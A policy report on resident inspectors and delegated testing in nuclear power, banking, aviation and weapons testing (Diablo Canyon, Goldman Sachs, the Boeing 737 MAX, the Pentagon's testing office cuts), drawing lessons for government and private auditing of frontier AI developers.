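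The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had about 150 resident inspectors in 2022. They visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check that the company has fixed the problems it recorded. Workers can bring them safety concerns in private. When something goes wrong, resident inspectors usually make the agency's first assessment.

NRC (2026), the inspection manual in force since July 2026, assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. A site should not go more than three working days in a row without an inspector. Inspectors must spend at least 50 hours a year at each site on nights, weekends or holidays, at times the company cannot predict.

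Specialists from the NRC's regional offices support resident inspectors by visiting to inspect particular subjects, and they brief the senior resident before meeting the plant's managers. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Survey of NRC's Support Provided to Resident Inspectors* (2014) found that residents generally had enough support but saw it as inconsistent.

Other rules are meant to keep resident inspectors objective. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism". Each resident spends at least a week a year inspecting another site. A manager watches each inspector at work once a year, where practicable, and assesses the inspector's objectivity in the written annual review. Residents usually live near the plant, but the NRC discourages them from joining social activities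 with people who work there.

### How long should an inspector stay?

The NRC has limited the length of postings since the programme's early years, and it has twice raised the limit.

| Date | Longest posting at one site | What drove the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 5 years, but not enforced | The agency feared that residents would resign |
| 1998 | 7 years | Budget |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts |

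Moving cost a resident an average of $7,700 after reimbursement in 1983, according to GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, recommended encouraging moves without requiring them. The NRC later applied the five-year limit, but by 1997 the rate at which residents left the programme had been rising for four years and their average experience had fallen (NRC (1997)). In 1998 the commissioners extended the limit to seven years, citing "the realities of the budget situation" (NRC (1998)).

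The commissioners approved the latest increase in September 2025 because the programme was still hard to staff, and they asked for a later assessment of how the change affects recruitment (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). None of these decisions was based on evidence that inspectors stay objective for longer than the agency had thought, and there is no good evidence that five years was the right limit to begin with.

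The NRC has also relaxed its rule against residents returning to a former plant, which normally applied even after another posting. A regional administrator can now approve a return after at least four years elsewhere, taking into account the other candidates and how many of the plant's senior managers have changed. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated a resident who had inspected one plant, worked for several years on matters involving its owner, and then become resident at the owner's plant next door. It found no breach of policy but said the agency's guidance was inconsistent, because one manual still set a seven-year limit while another allowed repeated tours.

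### The leak at Diablo Canyon

The best-documented failure of the resident programme involved a leaking pipe at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. In July 2020 an operator noticed water dripping from the backup system that supplies cooling water to one of the plant's two reactors. The pipe had a hole a sixteenth of an inch wide under damaged insulation.

NRC inspectors had reported a complete walk-through of that system three months earlier and found nothing wrong. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Event Inquiry into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight of the Auxiliary Feedwater* (2022) found from the plant's door records that nobody from the agency had entered the area of the leak during the inspection. The inspectors had spent about 5 hours on both reactors' systems, though the procedure budgeted 12. One official suspected that they had relied on documents and earlier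 visits. Another said it was unacceptable for inspectors to skip an area because they had been there 100 times.

The inquiry also found that half of the plant's partial walk-throughs from 2015 to 2020 covered the same two systems. Resident inspectors chose what to inspect, and their managers seldom picked a system at random to check.

The NRC disputed much of this. It said the leak had neither caused the shutdown nor endangered the plant, and the reactor was already off the grid because of another fault. In its answers to questions about the inquiry, the NRC added that inspectors had followed the policy and the pandemic guidance in force at the time. It still offered to improve training on corrosion under insulation, and Feitel (2022) welcomed that offer in *Reply to the NRC's Response to the Office of the Inspector General's*.

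The door records are hard to dismiss, whichever side is right about the danger. Familiarity may have harmed the inspection without making anyone friendlier to the company, since an inspector who knows a place well can easily assume it hasn't changed. An independent record of where inspectors go, like the one this plant kept, can help catch this problem because someone else can use it to check their work.

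### Influence above the inspector's head

Another investigation concerned senior NRC managers who did not work at a plant. In August 2019 they met informally with industry representatives, who asked them to halt experiments on a type of electrical explosion. A manager ordered a stop the same day. The agency had spent about $437,000 on experiments it could no longer use, and later reran them under essentially the same procedures, repeating about $377,000 of the cost. The inspector general concluded that undocumented contacts had influenced the decision to stop the experiments.

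The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Drop-In Meeting Policies and Procedures* (2022) found little guidance for these meetings between companies and NRC managers. Rotating all the resident inspectors would not have fixed this. A regulator that focuses only on its inspectors' friendships at the plant may overlook companies' access to the inspectors' bosses.

### Are the plants safer because of it?

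American reactors have become safer by several measures. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a staff paper for the commissioners, reports that events that could have led to an accident fell by about 60% over 25 years. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the early 2000s.

These trends cannot show how much residents contributed, because every operating plant has had them throughout, leaving none without them for comparison, and because plants also improved their equipment. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found things the plants missed, some of them significant, but did not say which were found by residents and which by visiting specialists.

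In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners adopted changes that, together with earlier and proposed ones, would cut routine inspection by 38%, from about 2,000 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site. They kept two residents at each plant and gave them some of the specialists' work (NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*). This is some evidence that the agency values having residents at the plants. The NRC considers the changes safe because the plants perform well and many inspections find little. The risk is that residents will work with fewer outside colleagues, who might notice problems the residents have stopped seeing.

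### Resident examiners in banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones all year. Federal law lets them look into all of a bank's affairs. An examiner-in-charge plans the work, and specialists cover subjects such as lending, trading and computer security. The team reads internal risk reports, questions managers, tests samples of loans and tells the bank what to fix. It gives the bank a rating, which the bank may not publish.

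Even a large team of inspectors inside a firm can miss a serious problem. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost at least $6.2 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data out of its reports to the OCC, and that examiners had not followed up when the traders repeatedly broke their risk limits.

### The New York Fed and Goldman Sachs

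After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had not acted sooner. Beim's confidential 2009 report described staff who were afraid to contradict their superiors, a search for consensus that weakened findings, and too much deference to banks. Some interviewees said that colleagues who managed the relationship with a bank had come to see things the bank's way, and one interviewee had noticed this within three weeks of starting the job.

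The New York Fed then hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it posted to Goldman Sachs in late 2011. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. According to her lawsuit, senior colleagues disagreed and pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts in September 2014.

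In one excerpt, New York Fed examiners discuss a deal in which Goldman would help the Spanish bank Santander look better capitalised. A senior official had called the deal legal but shady. After the examiners asked Goldman fairly mild questions, one of them worried about discouraging the company from disclosing such deals in future. METR admitted to a similar concern after its investigation at OpenAI. The examiners felt this pressure even though, unlike METR, they had a legal right to be at Goldman.

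The recordings are evidence from only one team, and Segarra, who made them, was a party to the dispute. The New York Fed denied her allegations and said it had fired her for poor performance. A judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, so neither account was tested at trial. Segarra also worked inside Goldman, so being stationed there did not by itself make an examiner deferential. Her superiors' attitude seems to have mattered more.

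### Rotation, cooling off and visiting teams

In 2013 the OCC asked senior supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore to review its work. In their report that December, they questioned its large resident teams, partly because examiners could lose their objectivity. The OCC responded in May 2014 with a formal rotation process for examiners at large banks and a bigger role for lead experts, but it kept resident examination. Lead experts compare the same risk across several banks, so they can tell resident examiners when one bank's controls are unusual.

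Rotation does not stop an examiner from hoping for a job at the bank. In the early 2000s the OCC's examiner-in-charge at Riggs Bank went to work for the bank, which later became notorious for handling money for the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. Congress responded in 2004 with a cooling-off rule. For a year after leaving government, a senior examiner cannot take a paid job at a bank for which they had continuing responsibility during at least two months of their last year in government.

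The rule does not stop examiners from joining a bank other than the one they supervised. In 2014 a former colleague gave a former New York Fed examiner, then working at Goldman, confidential supervisory documents about a bank that he had once supervised and that Goldman was advising. Goldman dismissed him and paid New York's regulator $50 million.

The European Central Bank (ECB) does more of its supervision from outside. Since 2014 it has supervised the euro area's largest banks through joint teams of its own staff and national officials, who follow each bank mainly from their own offices. For a closer look, it sends a separate inspection team with a fixed subject and timetable. The inspectors work at the bank for weeks or a few months and write a report. They coordinate with the joint team but are organisationally independent of it, so they can disagree with its view. But they have less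 time to learn how the bank works, and a problem that arises between inspections may go unnoticed for longer.

### Are closer supervisors better informed or more lenient?

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied American banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn on a fixed schedule, so it could compare how both treated the same bank. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks were more likely to fail in states whose examiners were especially lenient. The study attributed state examiners' leniency partly to concern for the local economy, and found no support for the idea that they were hoping for jobs at the banks.

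*Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found a benefit of having supervisors close to the banks they oversee. After the OCC closed local offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out cash, borrowed more relative to their capital and became more likely to fail than similar banks nearby.

The two results are compatible, because an office near the bank may help supervisors notice risks while loyalty to the local economy makes them slower to punish. But neither study compared examiners with desks inside a bank to examiners without them, and both mostly concern banks far smaller than Goldman Sachs. They are therefore fairly good evidence about the effects of distance and local loyalties, but only indirect evidence about resident examiners.

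The amount of attention supervisors give a firm may matter more than where they are stationed. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more of the supervisors' time. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared these banks with similar ones that ranked lower only because their districts had bigger banks. The banks that got more attention held loans that were less risky, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

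### What would carry over to AI companies?

The right of access would be worth copying. An NRC resident inspector can enter a control room unannounced at any hour, while embedded evaluators at AI companies have so far needed an invitation. A government inspector stationed at an AI company could have a similar right to inspect training runs and internal agents at any time, and a private room where staff could raise concerns.

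The check that exposed the Diablo Canyon inspection would also be easy to copy. An AI company's computers can record which systems a tester opened and for how long. The tester's agency should hold those records and compare a sample with the tester's reports. If the company held them, it could learn what the tester was looking for.

The nuclear programme is also more open than the banking one. The NRC publishes its inspection reports, so outsiders could question the Diablo Canyon walk-through. The public learned of the argument over Goldman's policy only because an examiner leaked it. If the findings of an inspector stationed at an AI developer stayed secret, the arrangement would be closer to the banking model, even if the inspector had the same powers as a nuclear inspector.

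Other parts would transfer badly because a resident inspector at an AI company would have few settled rules to inspect against. Bank examiners have capital requirements and lending rules. Reactor inspectors have detailed procedures. Diablo Canyon's procedure for the leaking system lists about 175 components and the correct position of each, so an inspector can check whether a valve is set correctly. An AI inspector would often have to decide what counts as a fault while working beside people with strong opinions on the subject, which gives the company more room to influence the answer.

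Nuclear and bank inspectors also work for agencies with legal power over the firms they inspect. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, and bank regulators can restrict a bank's business or remove its managers. A resident inspector from the US center would have no such backing.

Rotating AI testers between companies would also be harder. The United States has about 95 reactors, many of similar design, so a resident inspector can spend a week at another plant without bringing much that a competitor would value. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a tester who moved between them would arrive knowing a rival's secrets. A cooling-off rule as narrow as the one for banks would not stop a tester from taking a job at a competitor.

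Posting an inspector to one site for ten years would make little sense in AI, where a company may replace most of its systems within a year or two. Shorter postings would therefore lose less knowledge than they do at a power plant, but they would need more people. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body auditing advanced AI in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees, as in nuclear safety. Placing two resident inspectors at each of the five developers that have agreements with the US center would take ten people, nearly all the technical staff its present budget could support. Almost nobody would be left to visit from outside and check on the residents.

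## What have aviation and weapons testing learned from leaving tests to the developer or taking them away?

American aviation regulators leave most certification work to the manufacturers, whose engineers know more about their aircraft than the government does. This arrangement also left the regulators with a poor understanding of a new system on the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed. The Pentagon lets contractors help test weapons during development, but separate organisations judge whether the weapons work in combat. That separation works only if those organisations have enough staff and the contractors do not control the evidence.

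### How aviation regulators delegate

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve a new aircraft design before airlines in the United States can fly it. The law lets the FAA delegate much of this work, and it has done so for more than 50 years. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the reasons: the FAA has limited staff, aircraft have become more complex, and manufacturers' employees know their own products best. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

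The present system dates from 2005 and has four steps:

1. The FAA authorises a company to act on its behalf.
2. The company appoints some of its own employees as "authorised representatives" of the FAA. Boeing had about 1,500 of them.
3. The representatives use inspections and tests to check whether a design meets the FAA's standards.
4. The FAA reviews their work, concentrating on the riskier parts, and issues a type certificate, which approves the design.

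The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety.

Before 2005, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers as its representatives, and each had a contact at the agency. Under the new system, Boeing chose and managed the representatives, and other Boeing staff stood between them and the FAA's experts. This saved the FAA from answering a lot of questions but made it harder for a worried engineer to reach the regulator.

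About 45 FAA employees oversaw Boeing's 1,500 representatives, or one for every 33. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and only six of those were senior.

### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

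In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, but later delegated that too.

The House committee's staff found several occasions when Boeing employees knew something important about the plane that did not reach the FAA officials who needed it:

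| Year | What people at Boeing knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic" | Four representatives learned of this, and there is no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| 2013 | Calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training | A representative agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system |
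| March 2016 | A redesign had made MCAS more powerful | Boeing did not update its certification plans or notify the FAA office overseeing it |
| June 2016 | MCAS could activate repeatedly, and a test pilot had struggled with this | A representative raised the problem inside Boeing, which made minor adjustments |
| 2017 | A warning that the plane's two angle sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft | A representative who knew did not tell the FAA, and Boeing kept delivering the planes |

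Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS failure within four seconds, so the 2012 result might have changed the FAA's view of the system. But no rule required Boeing to share the result. The representatives' job was to check compliance with particular requirements, and a dangerous test result did not necessarily mean the system failed to meet one.

The decision about how to describe MCAS may have been especially damaging. The FAA was supposed to keep control of new and risky features, but it depended on Boeing to tell it which features those were. A regulator can therefore follow a sensible rule about what to delegate and still delegate the wrong things.

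### Pressure on the representatives and their regulators

The representatives worked for the FAA in theory, but Boeing paid, supervised and promoted them. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, when certification of the MAX was at its height, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and some 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they did not see undue pressure as a significant problem.

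FAA employees felt pressure too. In a survey of the agency's safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. But the committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, including one about the MAX's rudder cables. The nuclear regulator's cancelled experiments were a similar case.

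### How much of this was delegation's fault?

It is hard to argue that delegating certification to manufacturers made flying generally dangerous. American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, when manufacturers were doing most of the certification work. But that record also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, so it is weak evidence about certification.

The MAX crashes had other causes as well. Boeing was in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus plane, and the mechanics and crew of the Lion Air plane left poor records of the faults on earlier flights. Communication inside the FAA was bad. For example, the officials responsible for pilot training didn't know that Boeing had redesigned MCAS when they let the company remove it from the crew manual.

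Official investigators disagreed more about how harshly to describe the facts than about the facts themselves. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing had withheld key information about MCAS (Claims Journal, 2020). The inspector general's later audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But it found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's system did not ensure that its representatives were independent enough. If the FAA and Boeing mostly followed the rules, enforcing the same rules more strictly would not have been enough.

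The FAA's shortage of staff matters for AI because a small agency is more tempted to delegate and less able to supervise the people who do the work. The US center can afford a technical staff only about half the size of the FAA engineering team that oversaw Boeing.

### The 2020 law and what Boeing got back

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but tried to repair it:

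- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them.
- The FAA approves the people whom large manufacturers choose as representatives, and gives them advisers at the agency whom they can contact directly.
- Managers who interfere with the representatives' work face civil penalties.
- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain decisions about critical systems.

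These rules address most of the failures in the table. But a representative still works for the manufacturer, and a new law can't quickly change how a company treats employees who raise problems. According to a later Senate Commerce Committee report on whistleblowers, the FAA was still investigating undue pressure at Boeing. Two of the 14 recommendations in the inspector general's audit are still listed as open. One is for the FAA to update its rule on adding new technology to old aircraft models, which was central to the MAX.

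The FAA also took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual plane is safe to fly when it leaves the factory. It did this for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after quality problems in production. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue certificates again, in alternate weeks with the FAA. Over eight months, the FAA found similar production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own, and it returned the whole job to Boeing on July 20, 2026 (FAA, 2026). It had already renewed Boeing's general authority to act on its behalf for three years from June 2025.

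The alternating weeks allow an unusually direct comparison between a government checker and a company one, since both were certifying planes from the same production system. The result favours delegation, though Boeing had a strong reason to behave well and knew the FAA was watching closely. It is also weak evidence about the failure that led to the crashes, because an airworthiness certificate covers whether a plane was built properly, and the MAX's main fault was in its approved design.

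Taking work away from a manufacturer doesn't guarantee better checks either. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. At the time, the FAA itself was issuing the certificates for all new MAX aircraft. But checking a finished plane is a poor way to discover that bolts are missing behind a panel. The FAA now says that letting Boeing issue certificates again gives its inspectors more time to watch assembly, where they have a better chance of catching such mistakes.

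### Two kinds of weapons test

The American military divides its weapons testing into two kinds. One, developmental testing, takes place while a weapon is being designed and improved. The contractor and the programme office (the military team buying the weapon) check whether it meets its technical specifications and fix what fails. They have to work closely together because the contractor's engineers need the results.

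In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as practical. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the American watchdog group POGO, describes the aim as finding out whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its specifications. For instance, a radio might have the required range but be too complicated for a tired soldier to use at night.

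Separate organisations run these tests. The Navy has a single independent command that evaluates its ships, aircraft and other systems, according to DVIDS's *Operational Test and Evaluation Force hold Change of Office Ceremony*. The command is independent of the programme offices but still part of the Navy.

Congress wanted testing to be more independent, so in 1983 it created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports directly to the defense secretary and Congress. Lawmakers worried that the military services were not testing weapons properly and that Congress was not getting the information it needed (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Rifles that jammed in Vietnam and the poor test results of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had added to these worries. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office.

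The services still run most of the tests, but the Director's office approves the plans for operational tests of major weapons, observes the tests and writes its own assessment. Congress receives that assessment before the Pentagon moves the weapon into full production. The Director can't veto a weapon, but the Pentagon has to decide knowing that Congress has an independent and possibly embarrassing report.

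### Why combine the tests?

Finishing developmental tests before starting operational tests is slow. Operational testers may repeat work the contractor has already done, and they may not find a serious fault until the design is expensive to change. The Pentagon therefore encourages "integrated testing", in which both groups plan and run some tests together. Engineers could use a missile launch to measure how the motor performed, while operational testers used the same launch to check whether the crew could use the controls.

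In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers earlier and test repeatedly as a design develops. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five.

In integrated testing, the two groups share the data but, as a safeguard, each analyses and reports on it independently. Federal law also limits the contractor's role in operational tests of major weapons. The contractor's employees can do only the jobs they would do in a real war, such as maintenance. A contractor that helped develop the weapon can't help set the criteria for collecting data or evaluating performance.

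People have long disagreed over how much time independent testing should take. Defense Daily's *Gilmore* describes an earlier dispute in which the House Armed Services Committee was looking for anyone who could slow down weapons programmes, starting with the office of J. Michael Gilmore, then the Director. Gilmore replied that operational tests could not give up rigour to save time and money.

### The cuts of 2025

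On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that affected the military's ability to get the best weapons to troops quickly. Hegseth expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

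The office had 126 civilian positions, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order reduced these to 30. The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight also fell, though by less. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the figures:

| | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
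| Civilian positions | 126 | 30 in June 2025; 45 in January 2026 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |
| Programmes per position | 2.1 | 3.8, using the January 2026 staff |

Some programmes left the list because the Pentagon cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight.

Former defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that cuts to the US Defense Department's testing office could get weapons to troops sooner but risked removing critical independent oversight (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*). Capaccio reported that members of both chambers of Congress later expressed support for the office in a non-binding statement that accompanied a defence spending bill.

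GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, sometimes on weapons they knew little about. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months because the order stopped a contract with the outside research institute that managed the data. Losing staff and data can leave a testing office unable to form a judgement, even if it remains legally independent.

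The testing office also lost influence. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the senior civilians whose jobs disappeared had put the testing office on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapons programmes. A junior official will find it harder than a senior one to tell a general that a favoured weapon doesn't work.

The evidence so far shows a higher risk of failure but no confirmed failure. GAO relied partly on employees' own accounts and did not report that the cuts had let a faulty weapon reach troops, though such a fault might take years to appear. GAO also did not set out to measure whether weapons had arrived sooner, so the main promised benefit is unproven too. The office missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected its testing, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its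 own oversight* (2026).

By the end of July 2026 the office had removed its annual reports, including old ones, from its public website. A defence official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them (Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026)). This concern is reasonable, because AI makes it easier to combine scattered facts. But the reports were already unclassified, and anyone who wanted the old ones has had years to copy them.

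### Can judgement stay separate when the data are shared?

In weapons testing, a developer and a government tester can gather data together, which saves time, while the tester alone judges what the data mean. But the developer can still influence an honest tester's judgment by influencing what the tester sees.

The 737 MAX is an imperfect test of this because the FAA also delegated much of the judging. But the agency still made the final decision to approve the design, without the 2012 simulator result or an accurate picture of the redesigned MCAS. A right to see all the data might have solved both problems.

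The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that when Boeing tested how pilots would react to an MCAS failure, it did not simulate the faulty sensor reading that could cause one. Such a reading also sets off other alarms, which the pilots of the two planes that crashed had to deal with but the pilots in the simulator did not. Even if the FAA had read all of Boeing's results, it would not have learned how pilots would cope with the failure and the alarms at once.

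Suppose a product has a fault that appears in two of ten possible test conditions, and there is time to test four. If someone picks the four at random, the chance of missing the fault is 33%. If the developer knows its product well and picks four conditions in which it expects the product to do well, the chance could be close to 100%. If the developer picks two safe conditions and the government picks two of the other eight at random, the chance falls to about 54%. Letting the government choose even two of the tests helps more than a very careful analysis of the results from four tests that the developer chose.

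This can happen even when the developer is honest, because engineers tend to test for the failures they have thought of, and they have often already fixed those.

The government can therefore test jointly with a developer and still judge the results separately, but only if the government tester also has some control over the data. It should help choose the tests, receive the raw results (including those from failed and abandoned runs), and learn of later design changes. It also needs to be able to order tests the developer would rather not run. The rules for major weapons provide much of this, since the Director approves the operational test plan and the contractor can't set the criteria for the data.

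A gap in those rules sometimes lets a programme avoid the tests altogether. The Pentagon has a faster route for developing some weapons, and in February 2026 the Director's office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts using it. Staff told GAO they worried that the military services could use this route to avoid certain operational tests.

Giving the government more control over the data also reduces the savings from joint testing, because government staff have to attend the planning meetings, understand the design well enough to suggest difficult tests, and notice when a result is missing. The FAA had two technical employees for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, which would probably have been too few for this work even if Boeing had shared everything.

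## Can the work be divided between insiders and outsiders?

A government can share testing with private evaluators and developers, but it has to decide who does which part. Government testers can more easily use classified knowledge, while private evaluators have so far seen more of what happens inside AI companies. Neither group is reliably independent, so it matters who chooses the testers, who pays them and who can stop them from publishing. No country has yet built a complete system of this kind for frontier models.

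### Three jobs and nine industries

Stein and colleagues split an audit into developing the test, collecting evidence and judging it. For a test made of exam-style questions, this means choosing the questions, running the model on them and deciding what the scores mean. They think nearly everyone can contribute to developing tests, and that developers will often help to collect evidence.

Their nine regimes are all American except the one for online platforms, which is European. They rated each industry as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on up to seven factors, such as how uncertain its risks are and how sensitive the information is. These are the averages:

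| Audit regime | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.7 |
| Airworthiness of civil aircraft | 2.4 |
| Medical software | 2.3 |
| Large online platforms | 2.0 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.9 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.9 |
| Risks of financial securities | 1.5 |
| Company accounts | 1.4 |
| Radio-frequency devices | 1.4 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.9 |

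Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing when the risks are uncertain, people outside the firm could suffer serious harm, the firm's claims are expensive to check and the information is sensitive. They also tend to do more when a few firms dominate the market, because there is less to audit.

AI's ratings range from just above financial securities to above nuclear plants, so the ratings alone are not enough to determine how much a government should do. People who expect catastrophic risks from AI will rate it near the top of that range and want public testers, while those who don't will rate it lower and be more comfortable with private ones.

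The study assumes that an audit system is effective when the auditors suit the industry's conditions, but does not measure the results. This matters in aviation, for example, where Stein and colleagues describe public bodies as heavily involved in all three jobs, yet the FAA left most of the examination of the 737 MAX to Boeing.

For AI, the paper recommends dividing the work by sensitivity. Public bodies, or experts they appoint, would be directly involved in tests that concern critical risks and need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors under public oversight could handle most governance and security audits, as well as simple black-box tests. For the most sensitive tests, the paper suggests a team of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior people from the developer. Given what happened with the 737 MAX, it would be safer if the developer's people took no part in judging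 the results.

This would take a lot of staff. The paper assumes that testing for a single threat could need up to a dozen auditors. At that rate, testing for hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons would need up to 36, about three times the technical staff the US center can afford.

### The case for mostly private auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that private organisations do most of the work, including the sensitive parts. It argues that governments struggle to hire enough experts and to keep up with new models. It also warns that giving governments control of the audits could concentrate power, because they already regulate AI and use it for national security.

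The government would still set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that oversees the accountants who audit American listed companies. The new body could pay higher salaries than the government does, inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, which would make it harder for any one government to control.

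The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically feasible, so a government that suspects a developer of hiding a model cannot settle the question by hiring a private auditor.

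Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could be chosen to do these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Robert Trager is an author of both papers, though, so they don't come from rival camps. The papers agree that a purely private system would be a mistake, and disagree mainly about who should run the deepest tests.

### Skill, access and conflicts of interest

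The evidence on skill does not clearly favour either side. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier safety evaluation. It estimates that METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, so a government can hire good testers.

The government can also lose the staff it needs for testing. CISA is one of the agencies behind the classified hacking tests. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. One administration can badly damage a testing system that relies entirely on the government.

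The dividing line that Stein and colleagues propose fits recent experience with access poorly, because the deepest access to a company's internal systems has so far gone to METR, a private organisation.

It may be better to divide the work by whose secrets each test requires. Testing a model's nuclear or hacking ability often requires government secrets, so officials or cleared contractors should do it. Investigating how a company monitors its AI agents requires company secrets, which employees may share more freely with a private evaluator than with an official.

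Dividing the work also helps with conflicts of interest, because the two groups are vulnerable to pressure from different sources. A developer may influence an auditor that it pays, and the White House can silence the US center, but neither can easily silence both. This protection fails if the government and the developer want to hide the same thing, or if the developer can refuse to let either group in.

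### An early attempt at delegation

In February 2025 the US center, then called the AI Safety Institute, chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. According to Scale AI, the two would develop tests together and the company would run them. Developers of any size could use the service and choose whether to share their results with the institute.

Scale argued that the government would otherwise have to build its own expensive testing facilities and would still be unlikely to meet demand. That is a reasonable argument for having a contractor run tests, but a weak one for letting developers keep the results, because a developer could do badly on a test and never tell the government.

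Scale AI also had a potential conflict of interest. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* notes that Scale mainly provides training data for AI, so the developers it would test were also potential customers. This mattered less because the planned tests covered subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding, where a false result is less dangerous than on a biological weapons test. To delegate higher-stakes tests, a government would need to receive every result itself and bar the tester from selling to developers.

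### Research centers between the developer and the NSA

For the classified hacking tests, the Federation of American Scientists prefers a different kind of contractor, the federally funded research center. Besides the two centers already mentioned, its candidates include parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The arrangement is modeled on FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a product and officials authorize it.

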